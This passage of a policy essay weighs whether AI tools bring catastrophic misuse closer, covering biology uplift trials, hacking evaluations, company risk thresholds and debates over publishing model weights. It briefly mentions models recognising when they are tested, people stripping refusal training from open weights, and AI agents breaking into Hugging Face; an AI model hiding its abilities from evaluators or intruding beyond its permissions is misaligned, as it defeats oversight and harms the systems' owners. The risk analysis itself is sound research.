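A great deal of knowledge about how to kill is already public. Most of it doesn't threaten to devastate civilization, for one of three reasons.

Sometimes the destructive act needs scarce inputs, as a hydrogen bomb needs fissile material. Scarcity protects the world only as long as it lasts, and a cheaper way to produce the material could end it quickly.

In other cases, defence is faster than attack, as it often is with software flaws. A disease would meet this condition if detection, clean air and respirators could keep the average infected person from infecting more than one other person. A remedy in a laboratory is not enough, because the defence must already be in place or reach people faster than the harm does.

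Civilization could also survive if each attack did only local harm. Everybody knows that a driver can steer a car into a crowd, and no government could keep this secret or ban every vehicle. If 8,000 people a year did something similar and each killed a hundred others, 800,000 people would die, more than the number murdered worldwide in a typical year. That toll would be horrifying, but Bostrom's threshold is 1,500 times higher. There would also be time to reduce the number of attacks through barriers, policing and changes in the law.

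A world could also be fairly safe if it met each condition only in part. Suppose again that each of eight billion people has a one-in-a-billion chance of acting each year, but scarcity keeps the means from 99 per cent of them, the police stop nine in ten of the remaining attempts, and defences make nine in ten of the rest harmless. Together these protections reduce the danger ten thousandfold and raise the median survival time from a month to almost 900 years.

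That result assumes that the protections fail independently, but the worst kinds of act would defeat several of them at once. Scarcity wouldn't stop the easy-nukes bomb because its ingredients are everywhere, ordinary policing wouldn't because gathering them looks innocent, and defence wouldn't because the bomb explodes too quickly for help to arrive. The only protection left against such an act is to monitor what everyone physically does.

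## Whether AI tools bring such acts closer

If the materials for a catastrophic act are easy to get, the main protection left is that few people have the skill to carry it out. AI tools could weaken that protection by giving untrained people some of what experts know. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much an AI tool increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with using only the other resources available. Much of the research on uplift concerns biology.

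The simplest way an AI tool could help someone carry out such an act is by finding and combining public information. The facts behind a dangerous method may be spread across hundreds of papers written for specialists, and a chatbot can gather and explain them in minutes. Sceptics reply that anyone could find the same papers with a search engine. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, accepts this reply for early chatbots but thinks it becomes less convincing as models get better at turning many sources into something a person can act on.

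Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on difficult written and programming problems. Participants with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four question sets that both groups answered, though the experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often scored higher alone than the participants did with them, so the participants were probably not using them as effectively as they could. The study took place entirely on computers, and answering a question about an experiment is much easier than doing the experiment.

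An AI tool could also coach someone through practical work, in place of the experienced colleague who would normally pass on tacit knowledge. A beginner whose experiment has failed could upload a photograph and ask what went wrong. This helps only if the advice is right, because beginners usually can't tell when it is wrong.

An AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, might do part of the work instead of explaining it. The user would then need less skill and fewer accomplices. The agent wouldn't back out from fear, as a human accomplice might, but the company that runs it might notice the plot and report the user. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself, obtained the materials, run unsupervised experiments to make a dangerous organism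 or released one.

AI might also discover dangerous possibilities nobody has thought of. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast from an American research organization, describes an experiment where AI models designed new viruses that infect bacteria, not people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the company's general-purpose models can design new proteins using only reasoning and computer code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on these designs showed signs of attaching to five intended targets, though specialized models helped supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test. Scientists want these abilities mainly for medicine, and neither result shows that AI can design anything able to devastate civilization.

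### Repeating the known and creating the new

Helping novices repeat known methods affects the premise that very many people can perform the act, while helping experts create new methods affects a different premise of the argument. If no known method could devastate civilization, a million novices coached through known methods might kill a great many people, but each attack would still fall far short of Bostrom's threshold.

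The help AI gives experts affects whether a devastating act exists at all. A team of specialists using AI might invent one, but few people could carry it out as long as it required specialists. The danger would be much greater if the invention became public and AI tools then helped non-specialists carry it out.

The effect of an uplift also depends on the starting point. If 1,000 novices each have a one-in-10,000 chance of succeeding at a task, the expected number of successes is 0.1, and a fivefold uplift raises it to 0.5. If 20 experts each have a 5 per cent chance at the same task, the expected number is 1, and a 1.5-fold uplift raises it to 1.5. The smaller uplift therefore adds 0.5 expected successes, compared with 0.4 for the larger one.

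### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on coaching comes from a randomized trial in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The participants, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that stood in for the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other half had only the internet. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

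Three of the tasks made up the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6 per cent). One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost equal, so the result is not evidence that AI made people perform worse.

The AI group did somewhat better on more detailed measures. It had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In the basic task of keeping a cell culture alive, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. Because few people completed the harder tasks, the researchers pooled all five in a statistical model. It estimated that access to AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data therefore fit anything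 from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit, though the model put the probability that AI helped at about 86 per cent. The researchers had registered the comparison of completion rates in advance but added the pooled estimate afterwards, so the pooled estimate deserves less weight.

The trial was also too small to rule out an important effect. Its designers had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to complete the core sequence. Because so few participants completed it, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant effect if AI had truly doubled the odds of success.

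The participants had some advantages over a real attacker, because the organizers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and let people do the tasks separately. But the participants had only eight weeks and could not study outside the sessions, whereas an attacker could keep trying for years.

Several details suggest that the participants struggled to use the models well. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because videos show the hand movements. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, and those who used the models more did no better at the cell culture task. Between weeks two and eight, participants with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced it would have helped.

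*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a later analysis of the chat records and laboratory notebooks, found that frequent bad advice from the models was another cause. In one task, participants had to choose materials from a list before starting laboratory work. The original paper counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of those 56 finished the task, so it looked as if most had failed for lack of practical skill. But many had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and 27 of the 60 used the wrong ones in their last attempt. Another four used an unsuitable method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, of whom 12 did, a success rate of 41 per cent rather than the 21 per cent calculated from the original 56.

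Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. If all 60 people had received good advice and then done as well in the laboratory as the 29 who chose correctly, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because those 29 may have been more capable to begin with. Even so, more than half of the 60 would have failed at the practical work.

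The trial is weak evidence about current models. AI companies released four new leading models while it was running, according to a post by one of the trial's senior authors for METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems. The post recommends running such trials about every six months. This one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

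The trial was still informative about how hard the work is for beginners. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core sequence, and several people lowered their estimates of the risk after seeing the result. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters also thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high.

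Those two numbers can differ because novices are only part of the danger. If novices accounted for a quarter of the risk and became five times as dangerous while everyone else did not, the total risk would double (0.25 × 5 + 0.75 = 2). The forecasters may have reasoned differently, for instance by taking a large uplift as a sign that the models would help experts too. Most outbreaks would also be far too small to devastate civilization.

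Some biosecurity specialists think inexperience is a weak barrier to misuse. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route needs only basic laboratory skills. They and their colleagues have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them. But experience can make work look easier than it is, as it did for the former Soviet weapons scientist until he went through the process stage by stage. The trial gives some support to each view. Beginners were much better at cell culture than the researchers had expected, even without AI, but more than nine in ten failed to complete the core sequence.

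### Experts and new weapons

Hong and colleagues did not test how much AI helps experts, who may be the greater concern. In Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian account of a *Guardian* report, the security scholar Filippa Lentzos says AI amplifies existing expertise without removing the need for it. Specialists quoted in the article see organizations that already have laboratories and scientists as the more immediate danger.

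A trial with experts would be harder to run. The METR post points out that expert teams are difficult to recruit, success in original research is harder to define than success at a known procedure, and dangerous research needs closer oversight. Most of the public evidence therefore comes from AI companies' assessments of their own models.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches "CB-1" if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches "CB-2" if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

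In the June 2026 system card for its Mythos 5 model, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic judged that the model had CB-1 capabilities but had not reached CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In September Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the thresholds for Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

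A tool can provide significant uplift and still stay below CB-2, because it can save a skilled team months of work without replacing its one irreplaceable member. Such a tool would speed up existing weapons programmes but would not empower many new actors. The CB-1 judgment is also compatible with the laboratory trial, because it applies to newer models and because "could meaningfully help" is an assessment of ability rather than a measured rate of finished work.

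These are largely self-assessments by a company that earns money when people use its models. Its warnings deserve somewhat more trust than its reassurances because a warning can put off customers and attract regulators, although it also advertises how powerful the product is. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the Mythos 5.1 assessment, found that Anthropic's newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May 2026. It urged the company to develop new tests with third parties, do more testing with human participants and carry out independent risk assessments.

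Reports of actual misuse are hard to interpret. Digi24 reports Anthropic's account of five cases in which researchers in unnamed countries tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins. Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so the requests alone don't prove bad intentions. In India, police investigated an alleged plot in which a doctor and others had used chatbots to look for information about a poison, but it is unclear whether the answers helped them.

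AI might also give people specialist tools that the tools' makers had withheld from them. Some developers of specialist biological AI publish only part of the information about a tool, either to protect its commercial value or to make misuse harder. The AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, has built a test of whether AI agents can re-create such tools from limited information, described in *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026). If they can, withholding a tool only delays its spread. A person who obtained one would still have to turn its designs into something physical.

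### Whether a cyberattack could be enough

AI's progress is clearest in hacking, because researchers can let a model attack a practice network and see at once whether it succeeded. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute found that models completed about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. The length of the tasks they could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored far higher than its Claude Opus 4.8 on skills such as writing programs that exploit software flaws, but only modestly higher than an earlier version of Mythos.

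Progress in hacking doesn't show that practical biology will become easy at the same rate. A program that fails produces an error message within seconds, and an agent can try again thousands of times. A failed experiment may take days to show that anything is wrong, and someone has to repeat it by hand or with laboratory robots.

Hacking is therefore the strongest evidence that uplift is growing, but it is weaker evidence that uplift could lead to devastation. NotPetya, malware that spread around the world from Ukraine in 2017, did about $10 billion in damage, according to a White House estimate. World GDP is about $110 trillion, so reaching Bostrom's economic threshold would mean losing at least $550 trillion over a decade, or 55,000 times the damage from NotPetya.

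The main reason for doubt is that people can usually repair what a cyberattack breaks. Engineers restore data from backups, replace machines and fix the flaw, and most of the economy recovers within weeks or months. To cause damage that lasts ten years, an attack would have to destroy physical equipment on a huge scale or set off something else, such as a war. To kill 1.2 billion people, it would probably have to cut off electricity, water and food in many countries until people starved.

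Such a collapse is possible because these systems depend on one another. If a blackout stopped the fuel supply, for instance, repair crews might be unable to reach the power stations. But countries use different equipment, operators can run some of it by hand, and governments would put enormous effort into repairs. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws before attackers do, although hospitals and water companies are often slow to install the fixes. A cyberattack therefore seems unlikely to devastate civilization unless it also starts a war or releases some other weapon, but nobody can safely test this at full scale.

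### The danger of obedient tools

Nielsen thinks the power that advanced AI gives its users is a more basic danger than AI escaping human control, which many people fear. He is writing about artificial superintelligence, meaning systems that outperform people at virtually any intellectual task and can act in the physical world. If some cheap method of destruction exists, such systems might discover it in a few years, even if people would otherwise have taken centuries to find it or never found it. Even a perfectly obedient system would be dangerous, because it would obey a user who wanted to cause a catastrophe.

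The argument depends on the claim that deep understanding is useful for both good and harm. Quantum mechanics led to modern electronics and much of molecular biology, and also helped lead to nuclear weapons. Nielsen doubts that anyone could have had the benefits without the weapons. He likewise expects that an AI system able to design excellent medicines would also know a great deal about harming people.

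Developers already train AI systems to refuse dangerous requests. This is part of alignment, which means making a system behave as its developers intend. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that refusal protects the world only if every such system refuses, including those that armies, rival governments and private groups build for themselves. These groups would disagree about which requests to refuse. He also thinks that alignment brings the danger sooner, because well-behaved systems attract customers and investors. ChatGPT, for example, succeeded partly because its developers had used people's ratings of its answers to train it to be more polite and less offensive than earlier chatbots.

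This goes too far if it means that alignment achieves little. A system that refuses to help with mass murder removes one source of help, and most would-be attackers could not build their own system. Nielsen accepts that keeping control of AI may well be necessary. He compares it to a swimmer's arm strength, which is needed to reach the Olympics but is not enough by itself. How much refusals protect people depends on how many organizations can build powerful systems, and on whether those organizations agree on what their systems should refuse.

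Nielsen thinks the best objection is that societies adapt. They have usually met new dangers with laws, inspections and better technology, and this time they would have AI to help them. He imagines asking people in 5000 BCE what would happen if everyone had a thousand times as much destructive power. They would have predicted ruin, but laws and institutions improved instead. He replies that institutions need time to adapt, and a sudden discovery might leave them none. The objection is strong if AI's abilities grow gradually and smaller disasters serve as warnings, but much weaker if a single discovery turns a harmless household product into a weapon.

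The argument also assumes that the laws of nature allow a cheap way to destroy civilization. If they don't, a superintelligent system can't discover one. Even if they do, the system might discover defences before weapons. Nielsen writes that the current arguments on both sides of the question "aren't very good", which he blames on the difficulty of the problem rather than the people working on it.

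John Sotos expects people using what he calls "savant" software, which is brilliant at one kind of task but has no general intelligence, to pose an earlier and greater danger than superintelligence. In his 2021 paper on the unimportance of superintelligence, he points out that a superintelligent machine with no connection to the outside world could do no harm. It would need something to act through, such as biotechnology, which people already control. The AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria give his view some support, since producing them took no superintelligence.

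Sotos treats the first superintelligence as one more actor added to the thousands of people who he thinks could already end civilization. But a program can run in millions of copies, and if it helps its users gain that ability, each user who does is another actor. In his formula, a hundredfold rise in the number of actors would cut the median survival time to a hundredth.

He may also underrate general intelligence well short of superintelligence. OpenAI notes that specialized biology models take substantial expertise to use and coordinate, whereas a user can switch a general model between tasks by changing a written request. Savant software mainly helps people who already know how to run it, but a general assistant could let many others use it too.

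## How widely capable AI should be distributed

How many people an AI tool empowers depends largely on how its developer releases it. The developer can publish the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone with suitable computers can run and modify it. It can instead offer a public service with safeguards against dangerous requests, or gate access by giving a dangerous capability only to users it has checked. The most restrictive option is to let nobody outside the company use the model. The choice also affects what the developer can do afterwards.

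| Release | What the developer can monitor | What it can correct | What it can recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Nothing that happens on users' own machines | Only a new version, which users can ignore | Nothing |
| Public service with safeguards | Requests and answers, though often not who is really asking | The model and its safeguards, for all users at once | The whole model, or one user's access |
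| Gated access | Requests, answers and the identity of each user | The same, plus the rules for admission | The same |
| No release | Its own staff and AI agents | Everything | Nothing is outside, unless somebody steals the weights |

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (AI Security Institute, July 2026) points out that a developer who publishes weights gives up these powers permanently, because people can copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it where nobody can monitor it. It also lists benefits of openness. Users can keep their data on their own machines and adapt the model to their work, no provider can change or withdraw a model they rely on, and some safety research requires the weights.

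Keeping a model private doesn't make it harmless. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, warns that some of the most serious future risks may come from companies using models internally, and that rules about release would not cover these risks.

Developers can switch between these options, except that they can't take back published weights. The French company Mistral began offering its Large 4 model through its own service on 6 October 2026, and could still have decided to withhold the weights until it published them on 29 October.

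### Release decisions in 2026

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 but limited its strongest cyber functions to a small group. Anthropic offers the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. Both companies can give different people different abilities because they don't release the models' weights. Anthropic was stricter with an earlier model, Mythos Preview, which it kept out of general release and gave to selected organizations for defensive security work, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (November 2026).

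Other companies continued to publish weights. Meta released the open-weight model Muse Glimmer in August. Mistral calls its trillion-parameter Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding. According to *Mistral Large 4*, a report by the Austrian news site News.at, Mistral admits the model could make real attacks easier and gives selected partners a specialized version. By Mistral's own count, the unmodified public version refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious cyber requests, but AISI notes that people who have the weights can often undo refusal training easily.

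Chinese developers, who publish many of the strongest open models, became more cautious during the autumn. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing its weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their new models. Z.ai instead published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, after carrying out security reviews and warning organizations about flaws in their systems. These companies had reason to worry, since researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organizations in 14 countries.

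DeepSeek then published conditions for releasing its own weights. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers, which the company applies separately to cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. If a model is weaker in one of these areas than the best existing open model, DeepSeek can release it after routine evaluation. If it matches or beats that model, it needs further analysis, mitigation and approval. If it reaches the global frontier, the weights stay private unless DeepSeek has documented a sufficient margin of safety. The company tests candidates for open release without the safeguards it uses on its own service, because people who download them would run them that way.

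Both cut-offs depend on what competitors have already built, so as the frontier advanced, increasingly dangerous models could fall into the middle tier, where the company's own analysis would be the only check on release. DeepSeek would also keep the record of its safety margin internally. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news report, raises the question of how much of this outsiders would see, and notes that the document was gone from DeepSeek's website the day after it appeared.

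Government rules on releasing AI models are patchy. The European Union exempts freely licensed general-purpose models from some legal duties unless they pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with a very large amount of computing. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed banning the export of AI tools capable of attacking critical national infrastructure. Because anyone abroad can download published weights, this would probably amount to a ban on publishing any model it covered. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models. It reportedly doesn't cover open ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints,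 because developers lose control once the weights are public.

### The case for restriction

A developer who withholds a model can still publish it later, but publishing it can't be undone, as with dangerous research results. If one successful misuse is enough to devastate civilization, this could justify withholding a model even when it would be very useful for ordinary purposes.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for restriction and discussed other ways to pursue the aims of open source. A company can serve some of those aims without publishing weights, for instance by giving independent researchers supervised access.

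In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a fuller programme. According to the summary in policy researcher Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), governments would track advanced chips, developers would lock down the weights of models that people could misuse, and technical safeguards would make those models less useful to attackers. The purpose is to keep catastrophic capabilities away from malicious people indefinitely.

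Toner agrees with most of their account of the danger. She accepts that advanced AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that society can't yet reliably prevent them. But she argues that restricting advanced AI indefinitely won't work, because the cost of matching any given level of performance falls quickly.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of more efficient training. More people can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and everyone gets better performance for the same money (the performance effect). A company with a huge budget therefore reaches a dangerous capability first, and by the time smaller developers reach it, the large company has something stronger. If a capability costs $1 billion to reach at first and the cost falls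 by two-thirds each year, after four years it costs about $12 million, which thousands of organizations could pay.

Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Controls on AI would likewise have to become more intrusive every year, yet would work less well. They would also fail as soon as one capable developer anywhere chose to publish, which is another example of the unilateralist's curse.

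This is a strong objection to a permanent ban but a much weaker one to a delay. Toner herself values the months or years that usually pass before an open model matches a private one.

### Comparing a model with what people already have

Some researchers would decide whether to release each model by how much risk the release adds. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) define this marginal risk as the risk an open model creates beyond that of existing technology. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method. An assessor specifies the threat, examines the risk that exists without open models, examines the defences that exist without them, presents evidence of the risk that releasing the weights would add, considers how hard it would be to defend against that added risk, and states the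 uncertainties and assumptions.

Showing that an open model can explain a dangerous procedure doesn't establish that publishing the model is dangerous, because a library book may explain it just as well. But Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that there was too little research to characterize the marginal risk, the danger open models add, for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A lack of evidence for added danger is a poor reason for confidence if hardly anyone has looked. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools. The laboratory trial with 153 novices did include such a comparison, since half of them had only the internet, but it didn't compare new models with older ones.

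A larger problem is that every release changes what the next one is compared with. Suppose each new open model makes a catastrophic attack 10 per cent more likely to succeed than the last one did. Every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, yet after 24 releases an attack is almost ten times as likely to succeed. Assessors could expose this cumulative increase by comparing every model with the tools available in some fixed year. The latest developer could still fairly reply that withholding its model would not reverse the increases from the previous 23 releases.

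The marginal risk can also grow after release, because users may train the model further and weaken its protections, or connect it to new tools. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that frontier models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, so evaluations before release may miss some risks. It recommends deciding in advance which changes should trigger a new evaluation. If that evaluation went badly, the developer could fix or withdraw a closed model, but could only warn defenders about an open one.

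### Buying time for defence

Toner calls the lag between the best private models and those available to everyone an "adaptation buffer". During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. She would use it to teach critical infrastructure operators about coming attacks, build new capabilities into defensive software, screen DNA orders and stockpile protective equipment. She suggests lengthening the buffer with limited delays to release and with better forecasts, which would let defenders start work sooner.

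In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such controls block good uses along with bad ones. They conclude that societies should also reduce the harm AI would do at any given level of capability and spread. Lennart Heim co-wrote both this paper and the earlier one about the falling cost of training.

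Estimates of the buffer's length vary. In May 2026 the research organization Epoch AI found that since January the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. It had earlier estimated three months.

AISI concentrated on hacking and tested two leading Chinese models. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro about as well as one released five months before it. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier, and V4-Pro did worse. AISI therefore estimated the overall lag behind closed models at four to seven months, compared with six to ten through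 most of 2025. The simulated network had no active defenders, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other subjects, such as biology.

Price also matters, because cheap attempts are easy to repeat. AISI estimated that a long run on such a network cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

It is hard to tell from these numbers whether the buffer is shrinking. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber gap at six to seven months, using a different measure and a newer open model. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The technology site The Decoder reports that a joint British and American evaluation later found the same of Moonshot's Kimi K3, though K3 beat GLM-5.2. An average lag is also a poor basis for predicting how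 long open models will take to match a sudden jump, like the one AISI saw in two closed models in April 2026.

Developers can usually fix a software flaw within a few months, but getting a new vaccine to the public usually takes longer, and improving the ventilation of millions of buildings would take many years. So if a country starts building its pandemic defences only after a private model gains a dangerous biological capability, it probably won't finish most of them before an open model has that capability too.

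Sayash Kapoor now puts much of his emphasis on adaptation. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he and his Princeton colleague Arvind Narayanan accept that AI can be misused and that restricting access might help, but they think it would gain a few months at most. They also think a defence that relies on a single chokepoint could collapse if a technical breakthrough made training cheap. They would rather spread protection across society through better software, screening of DNA orders and tracking of dangerous materials.

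Their main example is software that searches automatically for flaws in other programs. It has outperformed unaided people for years and anyone can download it, yet it became mainly a tool for defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do. They admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that for a time teenagers could bring down major websites. The example is encouraging for hacking but applies less to biology, where defenders can't send out a fix over the internet.

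Adaptation also requires many institutions to act, and often they don't. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government is bad at the patient coordination they recommend, which is partly why it is tempted to restrict a few companies instead. Toner is not confident in adaptation either, and would not expect it to keep up if several new threats arrived within a few years, amid economic and political turmoil.

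### An invented example

These positions are easier to compare with numbers, all of them invented. Suppose ten million people use a new model, one in a million of them wants to cause a catastrophe, and one in a thousand of those people succeeds each year because of the model. The expected number of catastrophes is

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 0.01 a year.

Delaying the release by four months removes a third of a year's risk, about 0.003 catastrophes.

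The value of the delay depends on the size of the catastrophe. At Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion deaths, the delay saves four million lives on average, and it is hard to imagine ten million users losing anything comparable by waiting four months. If the catastrophe would kill a thousand people, the delay saves about three lives on average, and the benefits of an earlier release could easily be greater.

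The next table varies one number at a time and holds the others fixed. The ranges are also guesses, but they give some idea of how uncertain each number is.

| Number varied | Range | Expected catastrophes a year | Avoided by a four-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 million to 100 million | 0.001 to 0.1 | 0.0003 to 0.03 |
| Share who want a catastrophe | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000 | 0.00001 to 0.1 | 0.000003 to 0.03 |
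| Yearly chance that each succeeds | 1 in a billion to 1 in 10 | 0.00000001 to 1 | 0.000000003 to 0.3 |

A tenfold change in any of the three factors changes the result tenfold. The chance of success matters most because it is by far the least certain. It depends on whether a devastating act exists, how much skill it takes and how much of that skill the model supplies. If no such act exists, the chance is zero and restriction prevents no catastrophe of this kind.

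The estimate should also count only the risk that the model adds. Suppose the same ten people would each have a nine in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year without the model, and a ten in 10,000 chance with it. Then the release causes only 0.001 catastrophes a year on average, and the other 0.009 would happen anyway.

The risk depends more on how many attackers get access to the model than on how many people use it. The example assumes that would-be attackers are as rare among users as in the general population, but people looking for a weapon will seek out a tool that might provide one. Bostrom's guess implies that 8,000 people worldwide want mass destruction. If a tenth of them got hold of the model, there would be 800 potential attackers instead of ten, and 0.8 expected catastrophes a year, whether the model had a million harmless users or a billion. A check that turned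 away nine in ten attackers would cut the risk by 90 per cent and could still let in nearly everyone else.

To see what a delay is worth, it helps to look at a longer period. Suppose that defenders can build something that makes nine in ten otherwise successful attacks fail, and that it takes them four months. Over ten years, the original numbers give these totals:

| Policy | Expected catastrophes in ten years |
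|---|---|
| Release now, no new defence | 0.100 |
| Release after four months, no new defence | 0.097 |
| Release now, defence ready after four months | 0.013 |
| Release after four months, defence ready by then | 0.010 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the defence. If defenders would have built it in those four months anyway, the delay contributes only 0.003. The delay contributes far more if the warning makes them build something they would otherwise have neglected. Supporters of adaptation therefore need evidence that defenders do more when a developer holds a model back. Z.ai's warnings before it published GLM-5.3 could provide such evidence, but nobody seems to have measured how many of the flaws the recipients fixed in time.

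### The power of the gatekeepers

When a developer restricts a capability, only the developer, its approved customers and perhaps its government can use it. Kapoor and colleagues count wider distribution of decision-making power among the benefits of open models. In the later essay, Kapoor and Narayanan fear that seriously enforcing restrictions would require licences for new models and limits on open weights, and that officials would eventually control which AI research and products people could share. These powers might never lapse, because new technologies would keep raising similar questions. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restriction to say in advance where they would stop.

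*Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, from the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, treats the harm that restrictions could do to liberty and innovation as a greater risk than open models themselves. That may be right for today's models, but it would be much harder to defend for a model that could guide a beginner through a devastating act.

Gatekeepers may also judge badly or unfairly. The Lawfare article warns about government reviews with unknown standards and contested legal authority. It suggests that approval might depend at least as much on good relations with officials as on safety, given the reported clashes between Anthropic and the American government. An analyst quoted by Ding and Anderson thinks the Chinese government increasingly sees the cyber abilities of its best models as strategic assets. A government that restricts a capability for this reason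 will probably keep using it itself.

Depending on one AI supplier can be dangerous because the supplier can cut off access. When OpenAI's agents recently broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, Hugging Face defended itself partly with GLM-5.2, an open model that no supplier could have taken away. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted by The Next Web calls this overstated, arguing that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

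Publishing a model's weights distributes power less evenly than supporters sometimes suggest. Mistral's examples of how to run Large 4 all use eight graphics processors, which few households own, so companies and governments gain the most direct control. Publishing weights after a delay doesn't make everyone equal either, because the leading developers have better models by then. A service that a company opens to the public may do more for an ordinary person than weights she can't run, though she then depends on the company's goodwill.

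Decisions about restricting access to AI should count the danger from concentrated power as well as the danger from attackers. With the original invented numbers, restrictions that stopped nine in ten attackers would prevent 0.009 catastrophes a year. If they also raised the yearly chance of an equally terrible abuse of power by one percentage point, they would do more harm than good. Nobody can measure either effect well, but the risk of abuse probably depends on how much is restricted. A company that withholds a few functions and lets everyone use the rest gains much less power than one that keeps an entire model for itself and its allies. Public rules for who gets access, and a right to appeal to somebody other than the developer, would limit abuse further.

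### All capable models, or particular capabilities

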